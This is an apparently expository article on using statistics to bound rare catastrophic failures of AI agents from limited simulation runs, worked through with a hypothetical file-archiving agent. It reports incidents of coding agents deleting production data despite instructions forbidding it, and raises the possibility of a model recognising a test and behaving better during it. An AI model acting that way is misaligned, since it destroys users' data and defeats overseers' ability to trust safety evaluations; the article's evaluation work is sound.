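# Bounding rare catastrophic outcomes from a limited number of agent simulation runs

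## What is being bounded, and what a run is

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read and write files, run commands, send messages and call other programs. Before developers give an agent access to real systems, they usually run it in simulation hundreds or thousands of times and look for disasters. Often they find none, or the worst run is only mildly bad. Bounding rare catastrophic outcomes means using those limited runs to work out how common or severe the unseen disasters could still be.

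The main difficulty is scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A behaviour that appears once in a million queries will probably go unseen in testing and then occur on the first day of use. Older safety-critical industries set their targets at the scale of use. For example, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

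The disasters can be as ordinary as lost data. Rabanser and colleagues recall that an assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a production database (the live data a business runs on) despite instructions forbidding it. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers an allegation that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wiped out a developer's work in under two minutes. Landymore's *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (2026) describes an agent that reportedly deleted the final cut of a season of a Swedish reality competition.

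### The running example

Suppose a company wants an agent to move and archive its files and clear out duplicates. Testers write 100 scenarios. A scenario is the task, the prompt and the starting state that the agent receives, for instance a nearly full server and a request to free up space. The agent attempts each scenario 10 times, which makes 1,000 runs, and it doesn't delete production data in any of them. The company then plans to give it 1,000,000 real tasks.

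A run, or rollout, is one complete execution of the agent on a scenario. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes it as a loop. At each step, the model receives a context holding everything that has happened so far and writes a response, which may include a command. The environment executes the command and returns a result, which is added to the context for the next step. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a trial and separates its transcript from its outcome. The transcript may end with the agent saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the file agent, the outcome is the state of the disk. Anthropic also defines "the agent" as the model together with the surrounding program that feeds it inputs and carries out its commands, so a company that changes that program has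 a new agent, even if the model stays the same.

A failure is a run whose outcome meets a stated definition of catastrophe, here the deletion of any production data. Before they look at the results, testers have to decide whether a deletion counts if a backup reverses it an hour later. A clean record is a set of runs with no failures. Each run also has a severity, a number measuring how bad its outcome is. For the file agent, this is the amount of data lost, whether or not it is production data. Most of the 1,000 runs lose nothing, a few lose temporary files, and the worst loses 2 gigabytes of old drafts. The tail is the rare, most severe end of the distribution of outcomes. Testers can define failure as any severity above a threshold or as a yes-or-no event. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the yes-or-no form is often the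 natural one for language models, and that it doesn't show how close a harmless run came to failure.

The failure probability is the chance that one run, drawn from a stated population of runs, is a failure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give a compact notation. Let x be the scenario and let Z stand for everything else that varies by chance during the run. The function c(x, Z) equals 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not. Each scenario then has its own chance of failure,

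f(x) = P(c(x, Z) = 1),

and the overall failure probability p is the average of f(x) over the population of scenarios. Jones and colleagues work with the same quantity for a single query to a language model and call it the elicitation probability: the chance that one fixed input produces the unwanted behaviour when the model is sampled once.

The same average can describe different situations. A p of 1 in 10,000 might mean that every scenario carries that risk, or that one scenario in 10,000 leads to deletion every time. Repeating the same 100 scenarios would eventually reveal the first kind of risk but would almost certainly always miss the second.

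Testers usually report the results of a finite number of runs as an upper confidence bound on the failure probability. If they repeated the whole experiment many times and computed a 95% bound each time, the bound would lie above the true failure probability in at least 95% of the repetitions. For 1,000 independent runs without a failure, the 95% bound is about 0.3%. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that this particular agent's failure probability is below 0.3%. That claim would require a further assumption about how plausible different failure probabilities were before the test began.

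### Where the randomness enters

Each scenario is run 10 times because the same agent, given the same files and the same request, may act differently each time. A seed is the number that fixes a random generator's output. A training seed fixes randomness in training, and so helps determine which agent training produces, while a rollout seed fixes randomness in one run. Chance also enters at places that neither seed controls.

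| Layer | What varies for the file agent | How testers can hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | The agent's learned weights, and with them its habits | Test one saved set of weights |
| Scenario | The task, the prompt and the starting files | Reuse the scenario |
| Token sampling | The next token (a word or fragment of a word) that the model writes | Set a rollout seed and match all other conditions |
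| Tools and environment | Command results, timeouts, clock time, live databases | Use snapshots and recorded tool outputs |
| Simulated users and other agents | What a simulated colleague asks for or approves | Use a script, or control the second model too |
| Hardware and serving | Rounding in the model's arithmetic | Run special code on servers they control |

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces how a small difference at one layer grows. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and a program draws one. A different token can become a different command, the command changes the files, and the agent reads the changed files at its next step. In principle, the model writes the same text whenever the weights, context, drawing procedure, arithmetic and state of the random generator are the same. But fixing the random seed does not keep a web page unchanged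 or prevent a timeout. Simulated users add another source of variation. Tests of conversational agents often use a second language model to play the customer, as Anthropic explains, and that model samples its tokens too.

Hardware is the least obvious source of variation between runs. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable one. Runs can still differ, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes with the load. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes which token is most probable. One prompt, sent 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different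 texts. With code that kept the order of addition constant, all 1,000 were identical, but the model ran more slowly. Few outside testers can require a commercial service to use such code, so for them a clean run at temperature 0 does not guarantee that the next run of the same scenario will be clean.

### Four questions about failure

People discussing a test like the file agent's tend to conflate four questions: how often failure occurs, how bad the worst outcome can be, whether any failure will occur across the whole deployment, and whether failure is possible at all. The same agent can look safe on one question and dangerous on another.

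How often an agent fails is a separate question from whether it can fail at all. Uesato and colleagues trained agents to keep a simulated humanoid body standing. In the median case, random testing needed about 110,000 runs to produce a single fall, so a test of 1,000 runs on such an agent would find no falls more than 99 times in 100. When the researchers searched deliberately for dangerous starting positions, they needed a median of only 33 runs to find a fall. That doesn't mean the failure rate is 1 in 33, because the search picked the positions for their danger. The search showed that the agent could fall and how, which helps an engineer fix it.

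One observed failure proves that failure is possible, but no number of clean runs proves that it is impossible. File permissions that block the agent from deleting production data can make that failure impossible. For language-model agents, knowing only that a failure is possible is not very informative. Unless the developer cuts off unlikely tokens, sampling gives every token a positive probability, so nearly every command the agent could type has some chance of occurring. Yang and colleagues therefore argue that safe deployment depends on how often such events might occur, not on whether they can.

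Whether any failure occurs across a deployment depends on the failure probability and on the number of tasks. If the tasks are independent and each has failure probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N tasks is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the file agent deletes production data once in a million tasks on average. Over 1,000,000 tasks, the chance of at least one deletion is 63%. To have a 95% chance of no deletions over the whole deployment, the company needs a failure probability of about 1 in 20 million per task. Jones and colleagues let each query have its own elicitation probability, and call the chance of at least one failure across the deployment the aggregate risk. They point out that this risk can be high even when no single query looks dangerous.

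The failure probability does not measure how severe the worst outcome could be, because the definition of failure puts the loss of one customer record in the same class as the loss of every record the company has. The deployment could also lose more than the 2 gigabytes lost in the simulation, since that was the largest loss in 1,000 runs and the deployment will have 1,000 times as many. Jones and colleagues define "worst-query risk" as the highest elicitation probability among a set of queries, so "worst" in their term means most likely to go wrong, not most damaging.

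### Why an average does not settle them

Most agent tests report a mean, usually the share of tasks completed. Rabanser and colleagues object that this figure does not separate a harmless formatting error from the deletion of files. For example, two file agents might each complete 90% of their tasks, but one deletes production data in 1 of every 100 uncompleted tasks and the other in 1 of every 100,000. Their probabilities of deleting production data on a given task are then 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. Over the planned deployment, the company should expect about 1,000 deletions from the first agent and about one from the second. A test of 1,000 independent runs might not reveal this difference, because even the worse agent has a 37% chance of getting through them without deleting production data.

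Weighting violations by severity is of limited help because rare, severe violations can produce the same score as more frequent, mild ones. Rabanser and colleagues define a safety score as 1 minus the probability of a violation times the average severity of violations, where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of runs scores 0.99, as does one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of runs. The researchers also report the two components separately, and they exclude safety from their overall reliability score because they regard violations as tail events.

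Good typical performance does not guarantee reliability either. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), Chan, Fishman and colleagues compared methods for training agents by trial and error on simulated robots and Atari games. The methods with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

### Which population the number describes

A failure probability means little without a stated population of runs. Defining that population includes choosing which scenarios it covers. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions, and calculates the uncertainty of each differently. Similarly, the file agent's testers can make a claim about their 100 scenarios, about all the scenarios they might have written in the same way, or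 about the million tasks that employees will assign. The company cares about the employees' tasks, but the testers sampled none of them for the simulation.

The other choice is whether the bound applies to this trained agent or to the training recipe, meaning the data, settings and procedure that produced it. Chan and colleagues measure variation across training runs separately from variation across rollouts of one fixed agent, and *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) does the same for agents that defend computer networks. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) argues that an observation about one trained language model is hard to generalise to the procedure that created it, and therefore provides 25 versions of the language model BERT that differ in their starting weights and in the order of their training examples.

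Changing only the training seed can make a large difference to how often a model fails. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a small Turkish language model trained with three seeds on identical data. The three versions failed 3, 9 and 18 times on the same 50-trial test. Luck within 50 trials does not plausibly explain a range from 6% to 36%, though the model has only 151 million parameters and larger ones may vary less. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a narrower spread among existing models that were each fine-tuned five times with only the seed changed. In the most extreme case, the resulting model could score 0.73 or 0.82 on a benchmark of harmful answers, depending on the seed.

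All 1,000 runs of the file agent used one set of weights, so the 0.3% bound applies only to that agent. If the company retrains it, even on the same data with a new seed, the bound won't cover the new agent, which has no runs yet.

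## What a record with no failures shows

### The exact bound and the rule of three

If an agent fails with probability p on each run, it gets through n independent runs without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is tiny, a clean record is what anyone would expect. As p rises, the same record takes more and more luck, and at some point testers can reasonably reject the value of p that requires it. They fix that point by choosing a small probability α, usually 5%, and solving

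(1 − p)^n = α

for p. The upper confidence bound is then

p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n).

For the file agent's 1,000 clean runs, treated for now as independent, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000), or 0.30%. An agent that deleted production data in 0.3% of its runs would have about a 5% chance of producing this record. If it did so in 1% of its runs, the chance would be about 1 in 23,000.

When n is large, the bound is very close to −ln(α)/n, where ln is the natural logarithm. Since −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, the 95% bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urges surgeons to remember the rule when they read of a complication rate of zero or have not yet had a disaster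 of their own, and recommends it for more than 30 patients. With only 10 patients, the rule gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

| Independent runs | 95% bound, no failures | 95% bound, one failure | 95% bound, two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% | 51% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.63% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.047% | 0.063% |
| 3.0 million | 0.00010% (one in a million) | 0.00016% | 0.00021% |

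Doubling the number of clean runs only halves the bound. To lower it from 0.30% to one in a million, the testers would need about 3 million clean runs, 3,000 times as many as they made. The company wanted a 95% chance of no deletions in a million tasks, which requires a failure probability of about 1 in 20 million. Showing that with clean runs alone would take roughly 60 million.

The figure also depends on the confidence level, which is a convention. The file agent's bound is 0.46% at 99% confidence and 0.07% at 50%. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, notes that the car industry sometimes uses the 50% level for vehicle components. A bound quoted without its confidence level is therefore hard to interpret. Testers should also state whether the bound is one-sided, because a two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% for the upper end, which gives an upper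 limit of 0.37% for 1,000 clean runs.

The choice of what to count can matter more than either of these. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested whether an AI evaluation procedure would wrongly accept a signal from components that had none. The procedure made no such error on 20 components, which gives a 95% upper limit of 13.9% on its error rate, below the 20% the researchers had set in advance as tolerable. Counting each component separately under each operating condition gives 54 clean trials and a limit of 5.4%, but the paper treats this figure as descriptive only. The file agent's testers could similarly count 1,000 runs and report a limit of 0.30%, or count 100 scenarios and report 3.0%.

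*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that the rule of three's pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds. Suppose the testers had watched for ten kinds of catastrophe in their 1,000 runs and seen none. Each kind has a bound of 0.30%, and adding the ten bounds gives 3%. But no run contained a catastrophe of any kind, so the bound on the chance of any catastrophe is still 0.30%. Testers can avoid the inflated figure by defining the combined event first and computing one bound for it.

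### After one or two failures

The same reasoning works when the record isn't clean. Instead of the chance of no failures, testers use the chance of seeing k failures or fewer, and solve

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i) = α,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs fail. This is the exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. For large n the 95% bound is about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two. One deletion in the file agent's 1,000 runs would thus have raised the bound from 0.30% to 0.47%. Getting back to 0.30% would take about 1,585 runs with only that one deletion among them.

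One deletion of production data in 1,000 runs moves the bound only a little. The bound concerns only how often deletions happen, and a clean record had not ruled out rates consistent with one deletion in 1,000 runs. The deletion does show that the agent can fail in this way.

### Changing the rules after the results

A confidence bound's 95% guarantee applies to the whole testing procedure, and it no longer holds if the testers use the results to decide when to stop or what to count.

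Suppose the agent's true failure probability is 0.3%. A batch of 1,000 runs will have no failures about 5% of the time, which is the error rate that a 95% bound allows. Now suppose the testers discard any batch with a failure, blame a glitch and start again, running up to ten batches in all. They will get a batch with no failures about 40% of the time, and whenever they do, they will report a bound that is too low.

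In a milder version, the testers plan 1,000 runs, see one deletion, and extend the test to 1,585 runs so that the bound returns to 0.30%. Each calculation is correct by itself, but the testers have given themselves two chances to pass, so an agent whose true rate is at the limit passes nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%. If they expect an occasional failure, they can commit beforehand to 1,585 runs and accept at most one failure.

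Redefining failure undermines the bound even more. If the testers see one deletion and only then decide that deletions reversed by a backup don't count, the bound drops from 0.47% to 0.30%. If they would have excused any deletion, their procedure would always produce a clean record, however dangerous the agent was, and the bound would carry no information.

An engineer who sees a deletion will naturally want to fix its cause, which raises the harder problem of whether the earlier runs still count. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count, and assume the fix changed nothing, than to start a new count. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reproduces their figures for a program that must have about a 99% chance of handling its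 next 46 requests. The program needs 4,602 clean requests if it never fails, a total of 9,229 requests after one failure, and 13,855 after two. If it failed on its 100th request and the engineers restarted the count, they would stop at 4,702 with no further failures.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that repairing a fault can introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much the repair could reduce reliability. This worry seems at least as serious for AI agents as for ordinary software, because developers often fix an agent's faults by changing the prompt or training the model further.

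### Precedents in software and driving

Doctors used the rule of three for complications that might affect one patient in several hundred. Engineers who applied the same arithmetic to safety-critical software had to bound much smaller probabilities. In 1993, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a 10-hour mission, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system that fails at that rate runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Waiting for one failure would therefore take more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

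The requirement was reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that even at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They concluded that no existing method could show that complex software met such a target, even if it did. They saw two honest options. A regulator could admit to deciding on other grounds, or designers could arrange the larger system so that it did not need such reliable software. British nuclear guidelines were an example of the second option. Under them, designers could never assume a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software.

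Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive an input and that testers can run much faster than real time. A system with one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, could reach their target in 1.3 years. The file agent is closer to this case than to flight control, because its target is per task and testers can run many simulated tasks at once. Money therefore limits a test of 3 million runs more than time does.

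Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but that the doubt had shifted to the test equipment, particularly the program that decides whether each outcome was correct. If the file agent's checker notices only half of all deletions, the true bound is twice the reported one. If it never notices a certain type of deletion, clean runs provide no evidence about that type, however many there are. The two researchers also complained that people kept attributing a fixed limit to them, such as 1 in 10,000. They had argued only that every kind of evidence has some limit, which depends on the system and the testers' resources.

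In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars and found that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles when they did the calculation.

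Measuring the rate takes more data than bounding it. An estimate to within 20% would require about 96 observed deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for the same hundred cars. For a file agent that fails once in a million runs, the same precision would require about 96 million runs.

Both calculations assume that the car, its software and the roads stay the same throughout. In a December 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who had helped to rework the RAND figures agreed that such assumptions are normally wrong but still found the calculation useful. If a company's evidence would be too thin even in the best possible conditions, the company is claiming too much. The researcher objected instead that the RAND approach ignores everything about a car except its mileage, although everyone who builds a self-driving car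 takes precautions that give some confidence before it reaches the road.

### What prior belief adds

An assessor can include that confidence by using Bayesian statistics. The assessor starts with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each failure probability is before the test, and multiplies it by the probability of the observed record under each value. The rescaled result is the posterior. Unlike a confidence bound, the posterior gives the chance that this particular agent's failure probability is below a given figure.

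The simplest prior is uniform, under which every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After n clean runs, the posterior density at p is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, and its 95% limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)). This is the classical formula with one extra run, so the limit for the file agent is again 0.30%.

For rare failures, the choice of prior matters a great deal, and even a uniform prior is not neutral. A uniform prior gives a one-in-a-million chance that the failure probability is below one in a million, and 1,000 runs without a failure raise that chance to about one in a thousand. An assessor who then concludes that the failure probability is almost certainly above one in a million is mostly repeating the prior. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight near 0 and near 1, and gives a 95% upper limit of 0.19% from the same runs. *The Role of Informative Priors in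 Zero Numerator Problems* makes the general point that priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions when no failures have been observed.

Littlewood and Strigini asked how strong a prior an assessor would need to reach an ambitious conclusion about reliability. With a prior meant to express ignorance, a program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again. Someone who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first observe a billion failure-free hours. They then considered an assessor who sees no failures in 1,000 hours of testing and wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours. In one of their examples, that assessor had to start with a 46% belief that the program would last a million hours, so the test contributed almost nothing to the conclusion.

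Few assessors could specify a full prior distribution without adding assumptions they can't defend. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is at or below some target. Infinitely many priors fit that belief, and the method uses whichever one gives the least favourable answer. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gave an early formal treatment of this method.

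After a clean record the worst prior has a simple form. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the failure probability is at most ε, and let p be the bound they want to claim. The worst case puts all of θ exactly at ε and all of the remaining 1 − θ just above p. The assessor's confidence in the claim after n clean runs is then

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to the driving problem, with a target 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the target needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that it matches human drivers. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. The RAND calculation gives 275 million.

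Applied to the file agent, with a target of one deletion in a million runs, the method gives a similar spread.

| Starting point for the file agent | 95% limit after 1,000 clean runs |
|---|---|
| Classical confidence bound, no prior | 0.30% |
| Uniform prior | 0.30% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.19% |
| 90% confident that the target is met, worst case otherwise | 0.075% |
| 10% confident that the target is met, worst case otherwise | 0.51% |

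Even the most favourable of these is about 750 times the target. More clean runs would bring the limit closer to one in a million but never below it, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates. The assessor also needs evidence for the 90%, such as file permissions that engineers have checked or a record of similar agents in use, and not just a general feeling that the model is well behaved.

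A worst-case prior can require far more testing than a convenient one. In the example with 46 requests, Salako and Muhammad kept only the probability that the uniform prior puts in each of three ranges. The number of clean requests needed rose from 4,602 to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they drew the boundaries. The increase came entirely from details of the prior's shape that an assessor would probably have chosen for convenience.

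Assessors who try to be conservative can also end up too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues warn that this can happen when an assessor reuses the worst prior for one question on another, because the worst prior depends on the question. Records that leave out detail can have the same effect. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that logs showing that a safety monitor failed, but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger, can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to use them cautiously. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) showed that if the tests may be correlated and the assessor starts with too little confidence, further tests without failures will eventually lower that confidence.

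*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is better to be candid than conservative, by stating an informative prior and using the whole posterior in the decision. That is good advice when the prior rests on evidence. But when two people at the same company would start from 90% and 10%, it is probably more useful to report the table above, with the reasons for each starting point.

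### How far a clean record should move a belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, avoids choosing a prior by asking how much a result should change whatever belief someone already holds. The paper compares two hypotheses about a model. Under one its harm rate is p_u, the unsafe value, and under the other it is a lower value p_s. A clean record of n independent trials has the likelihood ratio

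Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n.

Multiplying the odds of the unsafe hypothesis by the ratio Λ₀ gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio closer to 0 is stronger evidence of safety. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest shift that any single result can produce within a given testing budget.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. With that many prompts and rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely would lower their belief in the unsafe hypothesis from 50% to about 44%. With the file agent's 1,000 runs and the same two rates, they would lower it to 38%.

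The same record can be both strong and weak evidence, depending on which agents are compared. The 1,000 clean runs all but rule out an agent that deletes data in 1% of runs. But the ratio is 0.999 for an agent that deletes data once in a million runs compared with one that does so once in 20 million, so the testers have learned essentially nothing about the difference the company cares about.

Turning the formula around gives the number of trials needed to reach a chosen ratio τ:

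n ≈ −ln(τ) / [p_u(1 − r)],

where r is p_s divided by p_u. To halve the odds of the unsafe hypothesis when the safer rate is half the unsafe one, testers need 138 clean trials at an unsafe rate of 1%, 1,386 at 0.1% and 13,862 at 0.01%. If nobody can afford more than 100,000 trials, there is a boundary near 1.4 × 10^-5, or about 1 in 72,000. For rates below it, a clean record within that budget cannot even halve the odds. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

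That boundary depends on chosen inputs, some more than others. Comparing the unsafe model with a perfectly safe one, instead of one that is half as bad, only halves the boundary. Requiring a twentyfold shift in the odds instead of a twofold one raises it to about 6 × 10^-5. The budget matters most, because the boundary is inversely proportional to it. With 3 million trials, the boundary would be about 5 × 10^-7. A test that is infeasible now could therefore become feasible if simulated runs got cheaper. The scaling is harder to avoid, since each tenfold drop in the harm rate requires ten times as many trials.

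Kaur derives the required shift from how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than delaying a safe one should want τ = 0.01. That takes 915 clean trials at a failure rate of 1% and about 92,000 at 0.01%.

The paper's most surprising result concerns a single observed failure. One failure in n trials has the likelihood ratio

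Λ₁ = (1/r) × [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^(n−1).

Measured by the size of the shift, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean record only when the unsafe rate is below ln(1/r)/[2n(1 − r)]. When the safer rate is half the unsafe one (r = 1/2), this threshold is 1.33 × 10^-3 for 520 prompts and about 7 × 10^-4 for the file agent's 1,000 runs. At an unsafe rate of 1%, a clean record of 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure.

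At a rate of 1%, the unsafe model should fail about five times in 520 prompts and the safer one two or three times. A single failure is therefore evidence for the safer model, though weaker evidence than no failures. Kaur notes that a single failure becomes evidence for the unsafe model once the rate drops below twice the crossing rate, which is the rate at which one failure and none carry equal weight. Only between these two rates does a failure count against the model while carrying less weight than a clean record would have. Rare catastrophes lie far below the crossing rate, so a failure is much stronger evidence than a clean record, as intuition suggests. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, one failure in 520 prompts carries over 250 times as much evidence as none.

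### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur then applied these formulas to eight published suites, the largest of which had 2,100 questions. Seven of the eight are large enough that a model with a 1% harm rate would have less than a 5% chance of a clean record. None is large enough to meet that standard for a model with a 0.1% harm rate. Such a model would give no harmful answers on AdvBench 59% of the time, and none on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT 73% of the time.

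Comparing the harm rates of two models is harder than bounding the harm rate of one. If one model produces harm in 1% of cases and another in 0.5%, the suites have between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

The audit assumes the harm rates, so its results differ between suites only because the suites have different numbers of questions. Kaur acknowledges that the suites measure different things. XSTest, for example, measures how often a model refuses 250 safe prompts, while another suite is a multiple-choice quiz. The audit therefore doesn't rank the suites. It does show that a developer who reports "no harmful outputs in 520 prompts" should also report the upper bound on the harm rate, 0.57%, which is easy to compute.

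Developers rarely publish enough for a reader to calculate a confidence interval. Across nine public reports on frontier models, Kaur found one result that gave exact counts of both harmful cases and trials. That result, in Anthropic's report on Claude 2, was four harmful cases among 328 prompts. But the testers had sampled five answers to each prompt, and the report did not say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. The published figures support an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt, but they don't give the rate per answer, which is the one that applies to what users receive.

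### Independent trials, and sharper tests

This arithmetic treats the trials as independent. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and the file agent's 1,000 runs are ten attempts at each of 100 scenarios. If attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, a clean record is more likely at any given failure probability, so it is weaker evidence. In the extreme case, where each scenario either always leads to deletion or never does, the 1,000 runs are equivalent to 100 independent ones and the bound is 3.0%. Testers can correct for this if they can estimate how alike the runs are. The direction of the error matters most for Kaur's argument, because correlation between runs raises the boundary and makes even more harms too rare for a clean record to address.

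Another objection is that no competent tester only repeats ordinary tasks. Red teams, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, adapt their attacks to what they see. Kaur replies that the same formula covers them. Let q₁ be the chance that a procedure produces the harm if the model is unsafe, and q₀ the chance if it is acceptable. Each independent repetition that produces no harm multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). If a red-team campaign has q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, finding nothing divides those odds by nine. With ordinary prompts, where q₁ = 0.001 and q₀ = 0.0005, the same reduction would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure.

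The evidence from a clean campaign depends on the gap between q₁ and q₀. A red team that breaks safe and unsafe models alike 90% of the time learns nothing about a model's safety when it fails to break it. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, five clean campaigns provide less evidence than one clean campaign of the more discriminating kind. Kaur therefore considers attack success rate, the figure red teams usually report, a poor measure of a test's value. Each campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert tries a hundred attacks in it, each shaped by the last.

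The arithmetic in this reply is correct, and the reply is probably the most useful idea in the paper for anyone facing a very rare failure. But the values of 0.9 and 0.1 are illustrations, and measuring real ones brings back the original problem on a smaller scale. To estimate q₁, the file agent's testers would need what Kaur calls a positive control, an agent known to delete production data under some condition, which the red team then has to expose. If they build ten such agents and the red team catches all ten, the 95% lower bound on q₁ is only 74%, by the same formula that gives 26% for ten clean runs. With q₀ still at 0.1, a clean campaign then divides the odds by about 3.5 instead of nine. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires agents that everyone agrees are acceptable.

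The planted flaws also have to resemble the real one. A red team that reliably finds agents trained to delete files on a certain command may have little chance of finding an agent that deletes them because it misreads an unusual folder name. Kaur raises a related worry, that a model might recognise a test and behave better during it. In that case, the q₁ that testers measured on the control would be too high for the real target, and the clean result would be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

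A campaign with no failures also doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use, just as the deliberate search for the humanoid's falls didn't. To estimate that rate, testers must know how much more likely their choices made a failure and correct for it, as importance sampling does. Without that correction, a test that is better at exposing a particular flaw can make the company more confident that the agent lacks it, but the bound on the agent's overall failure probability stays at 0.30%.

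## What the worst observed outcome shows

The bounds so far are based only on whether each run failed, not on how bad each clean run was. The file agent's testers also know that the largest loss was 2 gigabytes. The runs support a precise claim about how often the agent will lose more than that, but they don't show that 2 gigabytes is a rough ceiling on its losses.

### The maximum as a tolerance limit

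The q-quantile of severity is the level that a share q of all runs stay below, so the 0.99-quantile is the 99th percentile. If the runs are independent, all n of them stay below it with probability q^n. The maximum therefore exceeds the q-quantile with probability

1 − q^n.

This holds for any continuous distribution of severity. Statisticians call a maximum used in this way a tolerance limit. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) credits the method to Wilks, who published it in 1941. According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), a German institute introduced it to nuclear safety in the early 1990s. Nuclear engineers often run a computer model of a reactor 59 times with randomly varied inputs and keep the worst result, because 59 runs are just enough to cover the 95th percentile with 95% confidence.

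| Percentile of severity | Runs needed for the maximum to exceed it with 95% confidence | Confidence from 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 95th | 59 | over 99.99% |
| 99th | 299 | over 99.99% |
| 99.9th | 2,995 | 63% |
| 99.99th | 29,956 | 9.5% |
| 99.9999th (one run in a million is worse) | 3.0 million | 0.1% |

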